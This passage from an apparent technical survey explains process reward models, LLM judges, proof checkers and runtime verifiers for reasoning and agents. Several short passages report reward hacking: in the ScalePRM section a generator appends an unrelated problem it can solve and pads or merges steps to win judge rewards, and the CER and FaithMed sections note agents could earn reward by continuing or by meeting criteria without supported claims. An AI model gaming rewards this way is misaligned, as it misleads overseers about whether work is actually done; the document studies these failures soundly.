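The new method had the best average, but PQM beat it on both sets of olympiad problems, and implicit rewards beat it on Omni-MATH. The researchers chose τ using scores on the benchmark's MATH problems, so some step labels influenced the result. The average is far below the 56.5 that the Qwen team reached with human labels and the same base model, although the training solutions were different.

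If a solution contains an error but reaches the right answer, by luck or because the generator repaired the mistake, this method trains the scorer to treat every prefix as free of errors. Jia and colleagues tested the method without this problem by using PRM800K and marking a solution as wrong whenever annotators had found a wrong step in it. These labels didn't show where the error was, but with the best value of τ the scorer came close to one trained on the full step labels. Much of the gap between training on final answers and training on step labels may therefore come from treating a correct answer as proof of correct reasoning, and less of it from not knowing where the error is.

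## Judges that write out their reasoning

The scorers described so far produce a number as soon as they have read a step, so any checking must happen in a single pass through the network. A language model can also write out a check before giving its verdict. In the remainder problem, it could multiply 6 by 16, get 96, and see that the remainder is 4, not 2. Researchers usually call such a verifier a generative process reward model if they trained it for this job, and an LLM-as-a-judge if they only prompted it.

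Zheng and colleagues describe these judges as working in two stages. The judge writes a critique of a step, then uses the critique and the steps so far to produce a score. The score is often the probability the judge gives to a word such as "correct" at the end of the critique. Training uses the ordinary next-token objective on examples of good critiques, so the judge can draw on the reasoning it already does well.

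*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a solver cuts a 1×1×1 cube from the corner of a 4×2×2 block and concludes that the surface area stays at 40. The paper's judge recalculates the original area and accepts the first step. At the second step it is initially unsure, then works out that the cut removes three unit faces and exposes three new ones. It then accepts the remaining steps. A person can read this reasoning to see why the judge accepted each step, which a score alone would not show.

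This judge is slow, however, because it typically writes 1,000–5,000 tokens per check. If a beam search compares 16 candidate steps of 50 tokens each at 10 points, the generator writes 8,000 tokens in total. At 2,000 tokens per check, the judge writes 320,000. Even if the 16 checks at each point run in parallel, the search has to wait for 2,000 tokens of checking before it can add another 50 tokens of solution. A one-pass scorer reads the candidates without writing anything.

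### Training a judge on a thousand checks

Khalifa and colleagues first tried open reasoning models as judges without further training. Changing a few words of the instruction could shift the F1 score on *ProcessBench* by three or four points. Some checks produced no usable verdict because the model solved the problem itself instead of checking the solution, or repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. With a 14-billion-parameter model, accurate checks mostly took under 3,000 tokens, while many inaccurate ones ran to 7,000 or 8,000.

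A small amount of training fixed most of this. The researchers had an open reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, check solution prefixes from PRM800K. They kept a check only if it was in the right format, was not too long, and agreed with the human label on every step. They collected 1,000 such checks, covering about 8,000 step labels, and fine-tuned reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on them to produce ThinkPRM. For comparison, they trained one-pass scorers from the same base models on all 712,000 labels, so ThinkPRM used about 1% as many.

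On the two hardest parts of *ProcessBench*, ThinkPRM beat the one-pass scorers by up to 8 F1 points. ThinkPRM judges prefixes, so it can give feedback during generation, and the researchers tested this with beam search on 100 of the MATH-500 problems. In that test, the 1.5-billion-parameter version led the one-pass scorer by about 5 points. Although trained only on mathematics, the 14-billion-parameter version also did better at choosing among finished solutions in other subjects, by 8% on graduate-level physics questions and 4.5% on programming problems. The physics set has only 86 questions, so 8% is about seven questions.

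These comparisons match the number of solutions or beams but not the total computation, and ThinkPRM uses far more computation per solution than a one-pass scorer. They therefore don't show whether a one-pass scorer would have done as well if the saved computation had been spent on extra solutions. Step labels also matter more than the 1% figure might suggest. A judge trained on 128,000 checks filtered only by the final verdict was clearly worse than one trained on 65,000 checks filtered by step labels. Training on those 65,000 also produced a better judge than training on the original 1,000.

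Spending more tokens on a written check can make it more thorough. Averaging four independent checks raised accuracy in beam search by more than 5 points. Prompting the judge to verify again also helped, and on 200 hard problems the 14-billion-parameter judge scored 15 F1 points higher than its one-pass counterpart. But an untrained judge got worse once its checks exceeded 16,000 tokens.

ThinkPRM has two weaknesses when used to steer a generator. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, because the model nearly always puts most of its probability on one next word, so they are poor at ranking several plausible prefixes. ThinkPRM also becomes more likely to judge later steps incorrect once it has judged one step incorrect, which is a problem for reasoning models because they often recover from mistakes.

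### Labels from repeated checks

ThinkPRM still needs human labels to decide which checks to keep. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) replaced those labels with a majority vote, over repeated checks, on whether each step was correct. They had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model check eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems, 16 times per solution, without seeing the correct answer. They then picked one check per solution that matched the vote on every step, and used about 63,000 such checks to fine-tune a 14-billion-parameter judge.

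The table compares this with other ways of producing the training checks. Two judges were trained with each method, one that writes only a verdict per step and one that explains each verdict before giving it.

| How the training checks were produced | F1, verdicts only | F1, with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check, criticised and revised | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Vote of 16 on the final verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
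| Vote of 16 on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| One check with the correct answer in view | 66.4 | 63.2 |

Showing the checker the correct answer helped less than voting on each step. Rahman and colleagues explain that the answer distracts the checker, which then accepts flawed steps in solutions that end correctly and rejects sound steps in solutions that don't. Judges that wrote explanations were also worse at locating errors than judges that didn't, in every row of the results. Rahman and colleagues built both kinds of judge from a model with no training in long reasoning, whereas Khalifa and colleagues started from reasoning models. Written explanations may therefore help only when the model already reasons well.

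The researchers also labelled 788 steps by hand. A single check matched their labels on 76% of steps, and the vote among 16 checks matched on 89%. If the checks had made independent mistakes, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time. Much of the remaining disagreement therefore probably comes from mistakes that the checks share, which more votes would not remove.

As built, ScalePRM's checks and judges all work on finished solutions rather than during generation, so a verdict on the third step can draw on what the solver wrote in the eighth. The researchers used the judge's overall verdict on each finished solution as the reward for training a generator. Training with the judge that explains its verdicts raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 44.1% for the judge that gives only verdicts and 43.9% for a check of the final answer. Explanations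 therefore helped in training, even though they had lowered F1.

The generator also learned to exploit the reward. Without strict rules on format, it appended an unrelated problem that it could already solve, and the judge gave full marks for that problem. When the reward included the share of correct steps, it split simple arithmetic into more steps, in one example lengthening a solution from 19 steps to 39. When each step's reward was divided by the number of steps, it put the whole solution into a single step.

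### Passing wrong steps and rejecting right ones

A judge can pass a wrong step or reject a right one. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, call these under-critical and over-critical mistakes. In one of their examples, a solver simplifies (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59, and the judge, Qwen3-8B, repeats the working and approves it. In another, the judge rejects a correct area of 4 × 5 square yards because the solver had not made clear which side was the length.

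In both cases the written check reads like a justification for a verdict that the model had already settled on. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked for the verdict in the judge's hidden state at the blank line just before it starts writing about a step. They had the judge check flawed solutions 16 times each and kept those where some checks missed the error and others found it. Subtracting the average hidden state before a miss from the average before a correct rejection gives a direction, d, that points towards strictness. They then added a multiple of d to the hidden state, h, at every blank line and rescaled the result to its original length:

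h′ = ‖h‖ × (h + αd) / ‖h + αd‖

α sets the strength of the push. With the best settings, the push cut under-critical mistakes on the *ProcessBench* MATH problems by a third. A second direction, built the same way from correct solutions, cut over-critical mistakes by 56.5%. The text of the checks changed too. In the example above, the steered judge calculated that −16 + 100 is 84 and gave the correct expression. So the verdict depends on the hidden state before the check begins, but the written check still matters, since the steered judge found the actual error.

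Pushing every check towards strictness also makes the judge reject more correct solutions. Zhou and colleagues' method, VerifySteer, chooses a direction for each solution. A small classifier reads the judge's hidden states for the problem and solution and estimates whether the solution is correct. The method pushes towards strictness if the solution looks wrong and towards leniency if it looks right. It makes no change at blank lines where the hidden state already points in the chosen direction.

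The table shows results on *Hard2Verify*, the benchmark of frontier mathematics, for Qwen3-8B in thinking mode and FARE-20B, a model fine-tuned as a judge. Computation is in trillions of operations per solution.

| Judge | Method | First errors located | Correct solutions accepted | F1 | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | One check | 18.0% | 78.6% | 29.1 | 70 |
| Qwen3-8B | Vote of 8 | 18.8% | 92.1% | 31.2 | 545 |
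| Qwen3-8B | VerifySteer | 21.5% | 76.2% | 33.4 | 78 |
| FARE-20B | One check | 28.5% | 76.2% | 41.5 | 8 |
| FARE-20B | Vote of 8 | 28.3% | 87.3% | 42.7 | 62 |
| FARE-20B | VerifySteer | 37.3% | 81.0% | 51.1 | 10 |

Voting made the judges accept more correct solutions but hardly helped them find errors. This fits the shared mistakes in Rahman and colleagues' labels. Steering did better with a fraction of the compute, though even in the best result here, the judge located fewer than 40% of the errors.

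Zhou and colleagues' judges and the classifier that chooses the direction both see the whole solution. Rejecting correct steps would be a bigger problem during generation than these figures suggest, because the judge would check every step. If a judge independently rejects 3% of correct steps, a correct 30-step solution has only a 40% chance of passing every check.

### How strong a judge has to be

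Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, so a judge might not need to be as capable as the generator. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on olympiad proofs written by models and graded by human experts. It compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, frontier models at the time, with four open models of 20 to 122 billion parameters. Each judge read a complete proof and called it correct or incorrect.

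The open models were modestly less accurate than the frontier models. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on correct proofs and on flawed ones, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap came mostly from leniency. On average, the open models accepted flawed proofs 13.3% more often than the frontier models did, but rejected correct ones only 1.1% more often. The open models were also much less consistent. When each judge assessed the same proof three times, the share of proofs that got the same verdict every time was up to 25% lower for the open models.

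Naik and colleagues read the flawed proofs that judges had accepted and found two common failures. Sometimes the judge repeated the faulty argument and agreed with it. Sometimes it found a gap, filled it with its own argument and passed the proof as if the solver had written that argument. One of their remedies uses this tendency to fill gaps by having the judge repair the proof and mark it incorrect if it needed any real repair.

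They used a coding agent to search for prompts that would catch such errors. With 12 prompts, the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS found all but 3 of 140 annotated errors at least once, while the strictest prompt alone found 108. But some of the prompts also rejected over a third of the correct proofs. The final method therefore makes 12 calls, five with a general grading prompt and seven with specialised ones, and accepts a proof if at least eight calls do. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one of the three datasets from 75.5% to 85.2%, about level with the frontier models, and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%.

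A mid-sized open model can therefore match a frontier model as a judge of olympiad proofs, but it needs a dozen calls per proof. It is uncertain how well this result carries over to unfinished proofs. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking made every judge reject more correct proofs, and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues suggest that judges using this prompt may overlook how a proof's overall structure resolves an apparent gap in one step. A judge given only the prefix can't see the rest of that structure.

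### Judging a coding agent before it finishes

A coding agent may take a hundred or more actions to fix one bug, and nobody knows whether the fix works until the tests run at the end. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces Contextual Early Reward (CER), a method in which a judge tries to predict the result from an unfinished run. The judge sees the task, the actions so far, their outputs and the current changes to the code, but not what the agent will do next.

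The target is the success probability of the prefix. The judge does not estimate it directly but writes a list of criteria for the task and the stage the agent has reached. Early criteria might concern whether the agent has reproduced the bug, and later ones whether it has tested its change. For one bug in the web framework Django, a criterion required that clearing a cache still work when a database query returns nothing. Each criterion k has a weight w_k, and the judge gives each run a score r_k on it, citing evidence from the run. The overall score is the weighted average:

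s = (w_1 r_1 + … + w_K r_K) / (w_1 + … + w_K)

The judge also gets lessons from earlier tasks. To create them, Yao and colleagues looked for groups of runs on past tasks where the judge had misranked more than half the pairs. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared the runs with their test results and wrote a lesson on what evidence to trust or distrust, and when. The researchers kept a lesson only if it improved the judge's ranking. The method therefore needs test results for many other tasks, though not for the one being judged.

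The search then works as follows:

1. The agent generates eight continuations of 20 steps each, starting from the bare task in the first round and from the best prefixes in later rounds.
2. A search tool retrieves the six most relevant lessons.
3. The judge compares the continuations and writes criteria that separate them.
4. It scores every continuation, along with the prefix that it grew from, on the same criteria. If some continuations tie, it writes further criteria for those.
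5. The procedure drops any continuation that scores below its own starting prefix and keeps the best of the others for the next round.
6. When the budget of steps runs out, the agent finishes only the best prefix.

Yao and colleagues tested CER on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, with two open models, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model served as both agent and judge. The comparison methods chose among eight separate runs. SWE-RM is a trained scorer for finished runs, and OpenHands Critic is one that can judge a prefix. The strongest alternative, adaptive rubrics, also has a judge write criteria for each task, but it judges finished runs and doesn't use the lessons. The table gives the share of bugs fixed and the millions of tokens used per task.

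| Method | Nemotron, fixed | Tokens | Qwen, fixed | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 58.6% | 3.2 | 64.5% | 0.6 |
| OpenHands Critic, first 60 steps | 60.4% | 7.9 | 63.4% | 4.1 |
| SWE-RM, finished runs | 61.6% | 25.7 | 67.6% | 5.3 |
| Adaptive rubrics, finished runs | 63.4% | 26.0 | 69.4% | 5.4 |
| CER, 20 steps | 64.8% | 4.0 | 68.6% | 1.9 |
| CER, 40 steps | 65.2% | 6.3 | 70.2% | 4.0 |
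| CER, 60 steps | 67.6% | 9.1 | 71.4% | 5.0 |
| Perfect choice among eight runs | 76.2% | 25.2 | 78.6% | 5.1 |

With Nemotron, 20 steps were enough to beat the best alternative using 15.3% as many tokens. With Qwen, matching the best alternative took 40 steps and 74.2% as many tokens. Qwen's runs are much shorter, so stopping early saves less. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of about two points, so the 2.0-point lead on Qwen could be chance, while the 4.2-point lead on Nemotron is more convincing.

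Some of the "prefixes" in these results were complete runs, because agents often submit a fix before the budget runs out. By step 60, only 17 of the 500 tasks still had all eight of Qwen's candidates unfinished. Yao and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on tasks where every candidate was unfinished. For Nemotron, CER led adaptive rubrics by about 2 points at every budget, even though adaptive rubrics had access to the completed runs. For Qwen, CER trailed by 1.1 points at 20 steps and led by 2.1 at 40.

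In an experiment on 100 tasks, writing criteria for each continuation separately, instead of comparing all eight, lowered accuracy by 4.0 points for Nemotron and 3.0 for Qwen. Removing the lessons lowered it by 1.3 and 2.3 points, respectively. More than half of the retrieved lessons came from the same software project as the task, so their value on an unfamiliar project is less certain. The judge also slows the agent, because generation has to pause for it after every round.

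Yao and colleagues think early prediction is possible because agents seldom abandon their first explanation of a bug, even though an agent that has opened the wrong file will often open a better one later. This resembles the early commitments that Chen, Yu and colleagues found in failed mathematical reasoning. The judge still needs more information than which files the agent has opened. The share of the correct files that an agent had opened predicted success only weakly at every stage, because many failed runs found the right files and then made the wrong change.

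### Ranking runs without measuring progress

The same idea can supply rewards for training. Yao and colleagues stopped each training attempt by a 9-billion-parameter agent after 40 steps and used the judge's score, minus the group average, as the reward. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the criteria for each training task in advance, using past attempts with known test results. The trained agent fixed 51.6% of bugs in the test sets, compared with 49.7% after training on complete attempts with real test results and 44.5% before training. It also used 52.7% fewer tokens during training, not counting those used to prepare the criteria. The margins of error, about one percentage point each, don't include variation between training runs, so the accuracy gain is less certain than the reduction in tokens.

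Shorter runs gave worse rewards. On one of the three data splits, the result fell from 52.7% with 40 steps to 49.8% with 30 and 48.1% with 10. The typical agent made its first edit at step 22 and first tested an edit at step 28, so a judge that stops at step 10 sees little more than the agent's initial exploration.

The judge's ranking agreed only moderately with the tests. Among 21,938 pairs in which one run eventually passed and the other failed, the judge had scored the successful one higher in 60.9%. Yao and colleagues put the typical range at 60–65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement can't be much higher when two prefixes are close in quality, because the outcome of each depends partly on luck. If one prefix has a success probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, the chance that exactly one succeeds is 0.52, and the chance that only the better one succeeds is 0.36. Even a perfect judge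 would therefore agree with the outcomes of such pairs only 69% of the time (0.36/0.52).

The judge also had an advantage over the tests as a source of rewards. In 43.8% of the groups it scored, all eight runs would have had the same test result, so the agent would have learned nothing from a pass-or-fail reward. The judge still found differences between the runs in most of these groups. The final accuracy suggests that these differences were worth rewarding on balance, though this is less certain.

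However, CER's scores cannot be compared across different points in the same run. Yao and colleagues took one Nemotron run for each of the 500 tasks and scored it every ten steps, without comparing it with other runs. The mean score rose from 0.431 at step 10 to 0.852 at step 100, although the 500 outcomes were the same throughout. If the scores were true success probabilities, their mean would have stayed equal to the share of runs that succeed, about 59% for Nemotron, even as some runs became more promising and others less so.

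The predictions' cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, also rose from 0.755 to 3.514, while always predicting 0.5 would give 0.693. The judge seems to have given credit for the amount of work done. CER can therefore rank runs that have all reached step 40, but the difference between successive scores would not measure progress, because an agent could earn a reward just by carrying on. A fixed cut-off for abandoning bad runs would fail for the same reason.

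### Yes-or-no criteria for medical reasoning

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FaithMed*, based their criteria for judging reasoning on the five stages of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the conclusion. They wrote 26 yes-or-no criteria with clinicians and tested them on 300 reasoning traces. An automatic procedure merged criteria that nearly always gave the same result, rewrote those that seldom applied, and removed those that almost every trace met or almost every trace failed. A medical expert edited the remaining 15.

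The model answers a question by alternating between reasoning and searching medical texts. A judge scores each step using only that step and the evidence from the previous search, so it could in principle score steps while the model is still working. It scores a search on whether it targets a real gap in knowledge, and a step after a search on whether it represents the evidence correctly and checks that the evidence fits the patient. In one case, a 12-year-old with leprosy has four skin patches. The untrained model picks the three-drug treatment for severe disease, while the trained model notes that severe disease starts at six patches and picks the two-drug treatment.

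FaithMed uses these verdicts for training. It compares each step's score with the scores of other steps taken with similar evidence in view, and adds the result, with a small weight, to the usual reward for a correct answer. The table gives average accuracy on seven medical tests for two small Qwen3 models.

| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6% | 52.5% |
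| Reward for the final answer | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Final answer plus one reasoning score for the whole run | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Final answer plus a score for each step | 47.8% | 61.2% |

Giving the whole run a single reasoning score added almost nothing. With a single score, an early search gets credit or blame for how well the model later interprets the evidence it found, which the search does not control. Scoring each step separately avoids this problem and accounted for nearly all of the gain. Step scores helped less for models that had first learned to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, adding only 1.1 and 2.1 points to training on final answers.

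The trained models also met more of the criteria, but this is weak evidence that their reasoning became more faithful, because the judge had rewarded them for meeting those criteria. In the last stage, where a model assesses its conclusion, they still met fewer than 20% of the criteria, such as admitting when the evidence is limited. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn to satisfy the criteria while making claims that its evidence does not support.

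## Programs and proof checkers that test partial work

A language model acting as a judge can make the same mistake as the solver and approve the wrong step. A program that multiplies 6 by 16 gets 96 every time, but it can only check a step written in a form it can run.

A program can give an exact verdict on unfinished work if the problem has a formal state, such as the position of every piece on a board, and fixed rules for changing that state. It can then judge a step from the current state and the rules, without the rest of the solution. In a planning problem, a program can test whether a move is legal. In a logic puzzle, a constraint solver can test whether the assignments so far contradict a clue. A compiler can reject a function before the rest of the software is written. Each check covers only one property, so code that compiles can still produce wrong results, and a legal move may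 not help reach the goal.

### What a proof assistant returns after each step

The proof checker Lean is also a proof assistant, which means it helps its user build a proof step by step. It keeps a list of goals, each with a statement still to prove and the facts available for proving it. The user, or a language model, enters a command called a tactic, and Lean returns either an error or a new list of goals. The proof is complete when the list is empty.

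The remainder problem used earlier depends on the fact that 3^(6k) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7, for every whole number k. If a generator starts proving this by induction on k, Lean replaces the original goal with two new ones:

1. Show that 3^(6 × 0) leaves a remainder of 1.
2. Show that 3^(6 × (k + 1)) leaves a remainder of 1, given that 3^(6k) does.

A tactic that evaluates numbers proves the first goal, and Lean then returns only the second. The same tactic fails on the second goal because k has no particular value. The generator can also mark a goal with a placeholder and come back to it later. Lean then checks everything else and reports the missing justification as a warning rather than an error.

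Lean checks whether a step is valid, but not whether it helps. To prove that 3 ≤ 10, a generator may propose to show that 3 ≤ 2 and 2 ≤ 10. Lean accepts this step because the two statements together would imply the original one. It then returns both as goals, even though the first is false. Lean also cannot check whether the formal statement matches the question. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 5 equals 0. If the person or model translating a question overlooks this, Lean may accept a valid proof of a statement that differs from the one intended.

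By late 2026, AI companies were publishing machine-checkable versions of some of their most important AI-written proofs. A reader of such a proof needs to check only the definitions and the theorem statement.

### A million labelled steps from planning problems

In a small planning problem, a program can check whether a step is valid and, if so, whether it helps. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, used such checks to label training data for step scorers. They wrote the problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which specifies when each action is possible and what it changes. Their planner, a search program, then finds a sequence of actions from the starting state to the goal, using a method that guarantees an optimal plan.

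At each state, their procedure samples several random actions, including impossible ones. It labels each action and translates it into a sentence. It then takes the first action of the optimal plan and repeats this from the new state until it reaches the goal. The table gives the five labels, with examples from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them.

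| Label | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | Pushing a box into a wall |
| Dead end | 0.25 | Pushing a box into a corner that is not a target |
| Backtracking | 0.5 | Walking into a side passage and having to return |
| Suboptimal | 0.75 | Taking a longer route to the same place |
| Optimal | 1 | Taking the first step of a shortest solution |

The procedure produced 984,974 labelled steps from 14,714 problems in 11 domains, or about eight labelled actions for every state along the optimal plans. It needed no annotators, and no language model had to complete partial solutions. Unlike labels from rollouts, these labels do not depend on how well a particular generator would continue them.

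The categories are exact, but their scores are a convention. A dead end scores higher than an impossible move, even though no solver can reach the goal from a dead end, whereas a generator that proposes an impossible move can try another. The procedure always moves forward along an optimal plan, so every labelled step follows a prefix with no mistakes, and the data contain no examples of recovery from a mistake. Scorers need such examples to judge reasoning models. The plans are also short, averaging about eight actions, because Pisano and Navigli excluded long ones.

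Even so, adding these steps to PRM800K and *Math-Shepherd* improved scorers on mathematical benchmarks and especially on non-mathematical ones. Training on precise labels from simple puzzles seems to help scorers judge ordinary reasoning too.

A rule-based verdict can also serve directly as a reward for the generator. Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, use the term "verifiable process reward models" in connection with structured reasoning, where steps have a form that rules can test. Such rules are harder to exploit than a trained scorer with text that merely looks right, but a generator can still exploit what they leave out. For instance, if every legal move earned a reward, the generator could collect rewards by moving back and forth.

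### Checking a trace while the model is writing it

Most reasoning traces have no formal state that a program can read. A model solving a maze mixes its moves with guesses, plans and second thoughts. *interwhen*, a framework by Bhat, Chanda and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research and three universities, has the model itself write out the state that a program needs. It works as follows:

1. While the model reasons, a monitor counts line breaks. At regular intervals it copies the prompt and the trace so far, which creates a fork.
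2. In the fork, the monitor adds a short instruction to write out the current state in a fixed format. The original trace continues in the meantime.
3. Verifiers check the extracted state in parallel with the main generation. For each rule, the verdict is true, false or not yet known.
4. If no verdict is false, the monitor leaves the main trace alone.
5. If a verdict is false, the monitor stops the model, discards everything written after the fork point, inserts feedback there and lets the model continue.
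6. The monitor allows five corrections. If the model needs more, the system returns "no solution" instead of an answer.

The third verdict lets a verifier wait for missing information. For example, if a shop allows customers to cancel only pending orders, a verifier cannot determine whether a cancellation would break the rule until the agent has looked up the order.

Running the checks in parallel saves time but is not safe for every action. In *Introducing Interwhen*, Lara and Sharma describe parallel checks for reversible tool calls. Irreversible calls, such as sending an email, have to wait for the check's result.

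### A maze, worked through

In one of the test tasks, the model is given a maze as text and must count the right turns on the path from the start to the exit. The procedure and wording below come from *interwhen*, but the path is invented. Positions are (row, column), counted from (0, 0) in the top left corner.

Suppose the model starts at (0, 0), moves down twice, then moves right and counts this as a right turn. At the next interval, the monitor forks the trace and adds the words "Let me output the current steps I have traced so far", followed by a template. The model fills in the start and exit positions, then lists its steps.

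| Step | Move | Turn, according to the model | Right turns so far | Result of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Down, from (0, 0) to (1, 0) | None | 0 | Correct |
| 2 | Down, from (1, 0) to (2, 0) | None | 0 | Correct |
| 3 | Right, from (2, 0) to (2, 1) | Right | 1 | Wrong turn type |

A Python program stores the maze as a grid. It tests whether each move stays inside the maze and avoids the walls, whether each position follows from the previous one, and whether the turns and counts are correct. The third step fails because someone walking down the page who turns towards its right-hand edge is turning left.

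By this time the main trace may have reached step 6. The monitor deletes the text after the fork point and inserts a message in the model's voice: "Wait, I made an error at Step 3." The message explains the error and ends with a promise to retrace the path more carefully. The wrong third step stays in the trace because it came before the fork, but the correction follows it. The model continues with one left turn and no right turns.

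Once an extracted path reaches the exit without an error, the monitor inserts a message that the path is correct and asks for the final answer. If the model finishes reasoning before then, it must write its path in the same template for a last check.

### Results on puzzles and code

The table compares how Qwen3-30B, a small open model, performs with ordinary reasoning and with *interwhen*. The token figures include the forks and any text the model had to rewrite.

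| Task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, *interwhen* | Tokens, relative to ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 88.5% | 97.7% | 133% |
| Positions of objects on a map | 74.7% | 84.7% | 153% |
| Making 24 from four numbers | 95.0% | 97.2% | 62% |
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 95.5% | 98.5% | 109% |
| Writing Lean code | 56.1% | 71.6% | 134% |
| Writing Lean specifications | 25.4% | 37.0% | 127% |

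The model used fewer tokens on the number game because the verifier can confirm a complete solution, so the model can stop as soon as it finds one. On the Lean tasks, the verifier tests only whether the code compiles. This check still helped because, according to Bhat and colleagues, the model had more trouble with Lean's syntax than with the logic of the problems.

To test whether the intermediate checks mattered, the researchers also ran the same verifiers on finished answers only, giving the model a second attempt if the first failed. This scored 88.8% on the mazes and 74.8% on the maps, barely above ordinary reasoning. Adding the intermediate checks raised the scores to 97.9% and 85.3%. In the number game, where a program can fully check the answer, the two methods scored almost the same, at 98.5% and 98.6%. Intermediate checks are therefore most useful when it is hard to tell from the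 final answer whether the reasoning was right.

Part of the maze result may be due to feedback that gives away the answer. Some questions ask whether the exit lies in a certain direction from the start, and one feedback message tells the model that its yes-or-no answer to such a question is incorrect, which leaves only the right one.

### Verifiers written from a policy document

Programs that check mazes are easy to write by hand, but a company's rules for customer service usually exist only in prose. Bhat and colleagues have a frontier language model translate each rule into a formal specification and write a program that checks it. In their Lean version, the model must also prove that the program matches the specification, and the system accepts the program only if Lean accepts the proof. For example, one retail policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card.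 The specification defines which methods are allowed, and the program compares them with the method in the agent's tool call.

The proof can't show that the specification matches the policy's meaning, so a person compares the two. The reviewer found no mismatches in the 20 rules of a telecom policy. Generating the verifiers for that policy cost about $2.

The researchers tested the method on 114 telecom tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents. Besides the policy rules, they used two other sources of checks. They ran the agent on ten training tasks and added to the policy the rules they found that the benchmark enforced but the policy didn't mention. They also built a completeness check, which lists the actions a customer's request requires and tests whether the agent has carried them out before it finishes.

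| Verifiers | Success rate | Tokens, relative to no verifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 100% |
| Completeness check only | 38.7% | 112% |
| Written policy only | 42.1% | 117% |
| Written policy and added rules | 71.1% | 97% |
| All three | 87.7% | 97% |

The written policy accounts for about 10 points of the rise from 32% to 88%. The rest came after the researchers added the unwritten rules and the completeness check. A fairer test of verification would put the unwritten rules in the unmonitored agent's prompt too, but these rows don't include that comparison. The system also did less well in a version of the tasks with a simulated customer, where success rose from 24.6% to 55.3%.

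Stricter checks can make an agent less useful. On AgentSafetyBench, which tests whether agents avoid unsafe actions, verifiers raised the safety score from 48.8% to 72.3%. But on tasks the agent could have completed safely, its helpfulness fell from 98.2% to 89.3%.

### How far the guarantee goes

Bhat and colleagues call *interwhen* sound with respect to its verifiers because it returns only answers that satisfy them. But the verifiers check the state extracted in the fork, not the trace itself. If the model copies its state incorrectly, a verifier can miss a real error or interrupt correct reasoning.

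Bhat and colleagues compared about 12,000 extracted maze states with the true ones. Five were wrong, and in 15 cases the extraction returned nothing, so the model continued unchecked. If each maze needed ten checks, a wrong extraction would affect about 0.4% of mazes. For the agents, they found no errors in 14,587 tool calls, which a program can read directly, or in 398 values that a small language model extracted from customers' messages. Extraction errors weaken the guarantee only slightly in these tests, but coordinates and account numbers are easy to copy, and the researchers caution that other kinds of input may produce more errors.

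The researchers also give a mathematical argument that feedback makes a run more likely to follow the rules. With a verifier that makes no mistakes, the argument reduces to Gan and colleagues' formula for recovery from errors, with fixed values of α and β. α is the chance that a step breaks a rule, and β is the chance that the next step restores compliance. For two telecom rules, they estimated α at 0.45 and put β at 0 without feedback and 1 with it. Measured compliance rose from 62% to 100%.

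The formula predicts the direction of this change but not its size. Starting from full compliance, it gives 0.55 after one step with feedback, 0.75 after two and 0.66 after three, then settles near 0.69 without returning to 1. It probably gets the size wrong because violations in the formula stand until the next step, while the real system can catch a forbidden tool call and have the agent replace it.

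A larger weakness is that the guarantee covers only the rules someone has thought to specify, so an agent can satisfy every rule and still fail. When the verifiers covered only the written policy, the agent failed more than half of the telecom tasks.

### Translating a whole trace into a checkable language

*interwhen* extracts only the facts that its verifiers need. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) instead translates the whole trace into a small formal language after it is finished. A language model first extracts the facts, assumptions and constraints from the problem without seeing the solution, so that it can't leave out a constraint that the solution violates. It then translates the solution into steps, each listing the earlier facts it depends on.

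A program recalculates the arithmetic, tests any constraints in mathematical form, and rejects any step that relies on a later one. For a deduction in words, a language model judges whether the claim follows from the listed premises. If the system finds errors, the solver receives their locations and tries again, up to five times.

Most of these checks use only earlier steps, so they could in principle run on a prefix. The exceptions are the tests of whether the solution reaches its goal and whether the conclusion follows. However, translating every prefix of a long trace would take a lot of computation, and *VeryTrace* is already slow because it checks each step.

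Zhong and colleagues tested the method on 30 competition problems from AIME 2025, on robot planning, and on questions about family relationships in stories. The table gives the results for a Qwen3 thinking model with 80 billion parameters. The comparison method is chain-of-verification, in which the model writes questions to check its own answer.

| Method | AIME 2025 | Robot planning | Family relationships |
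|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 83.3% | 60.3% | 36.0% |
| Chain-of-verification | 86.7% | 70.0% | 70.3% |
| *VeryTrace* | 90.0% | 89.3% | 70.0% |

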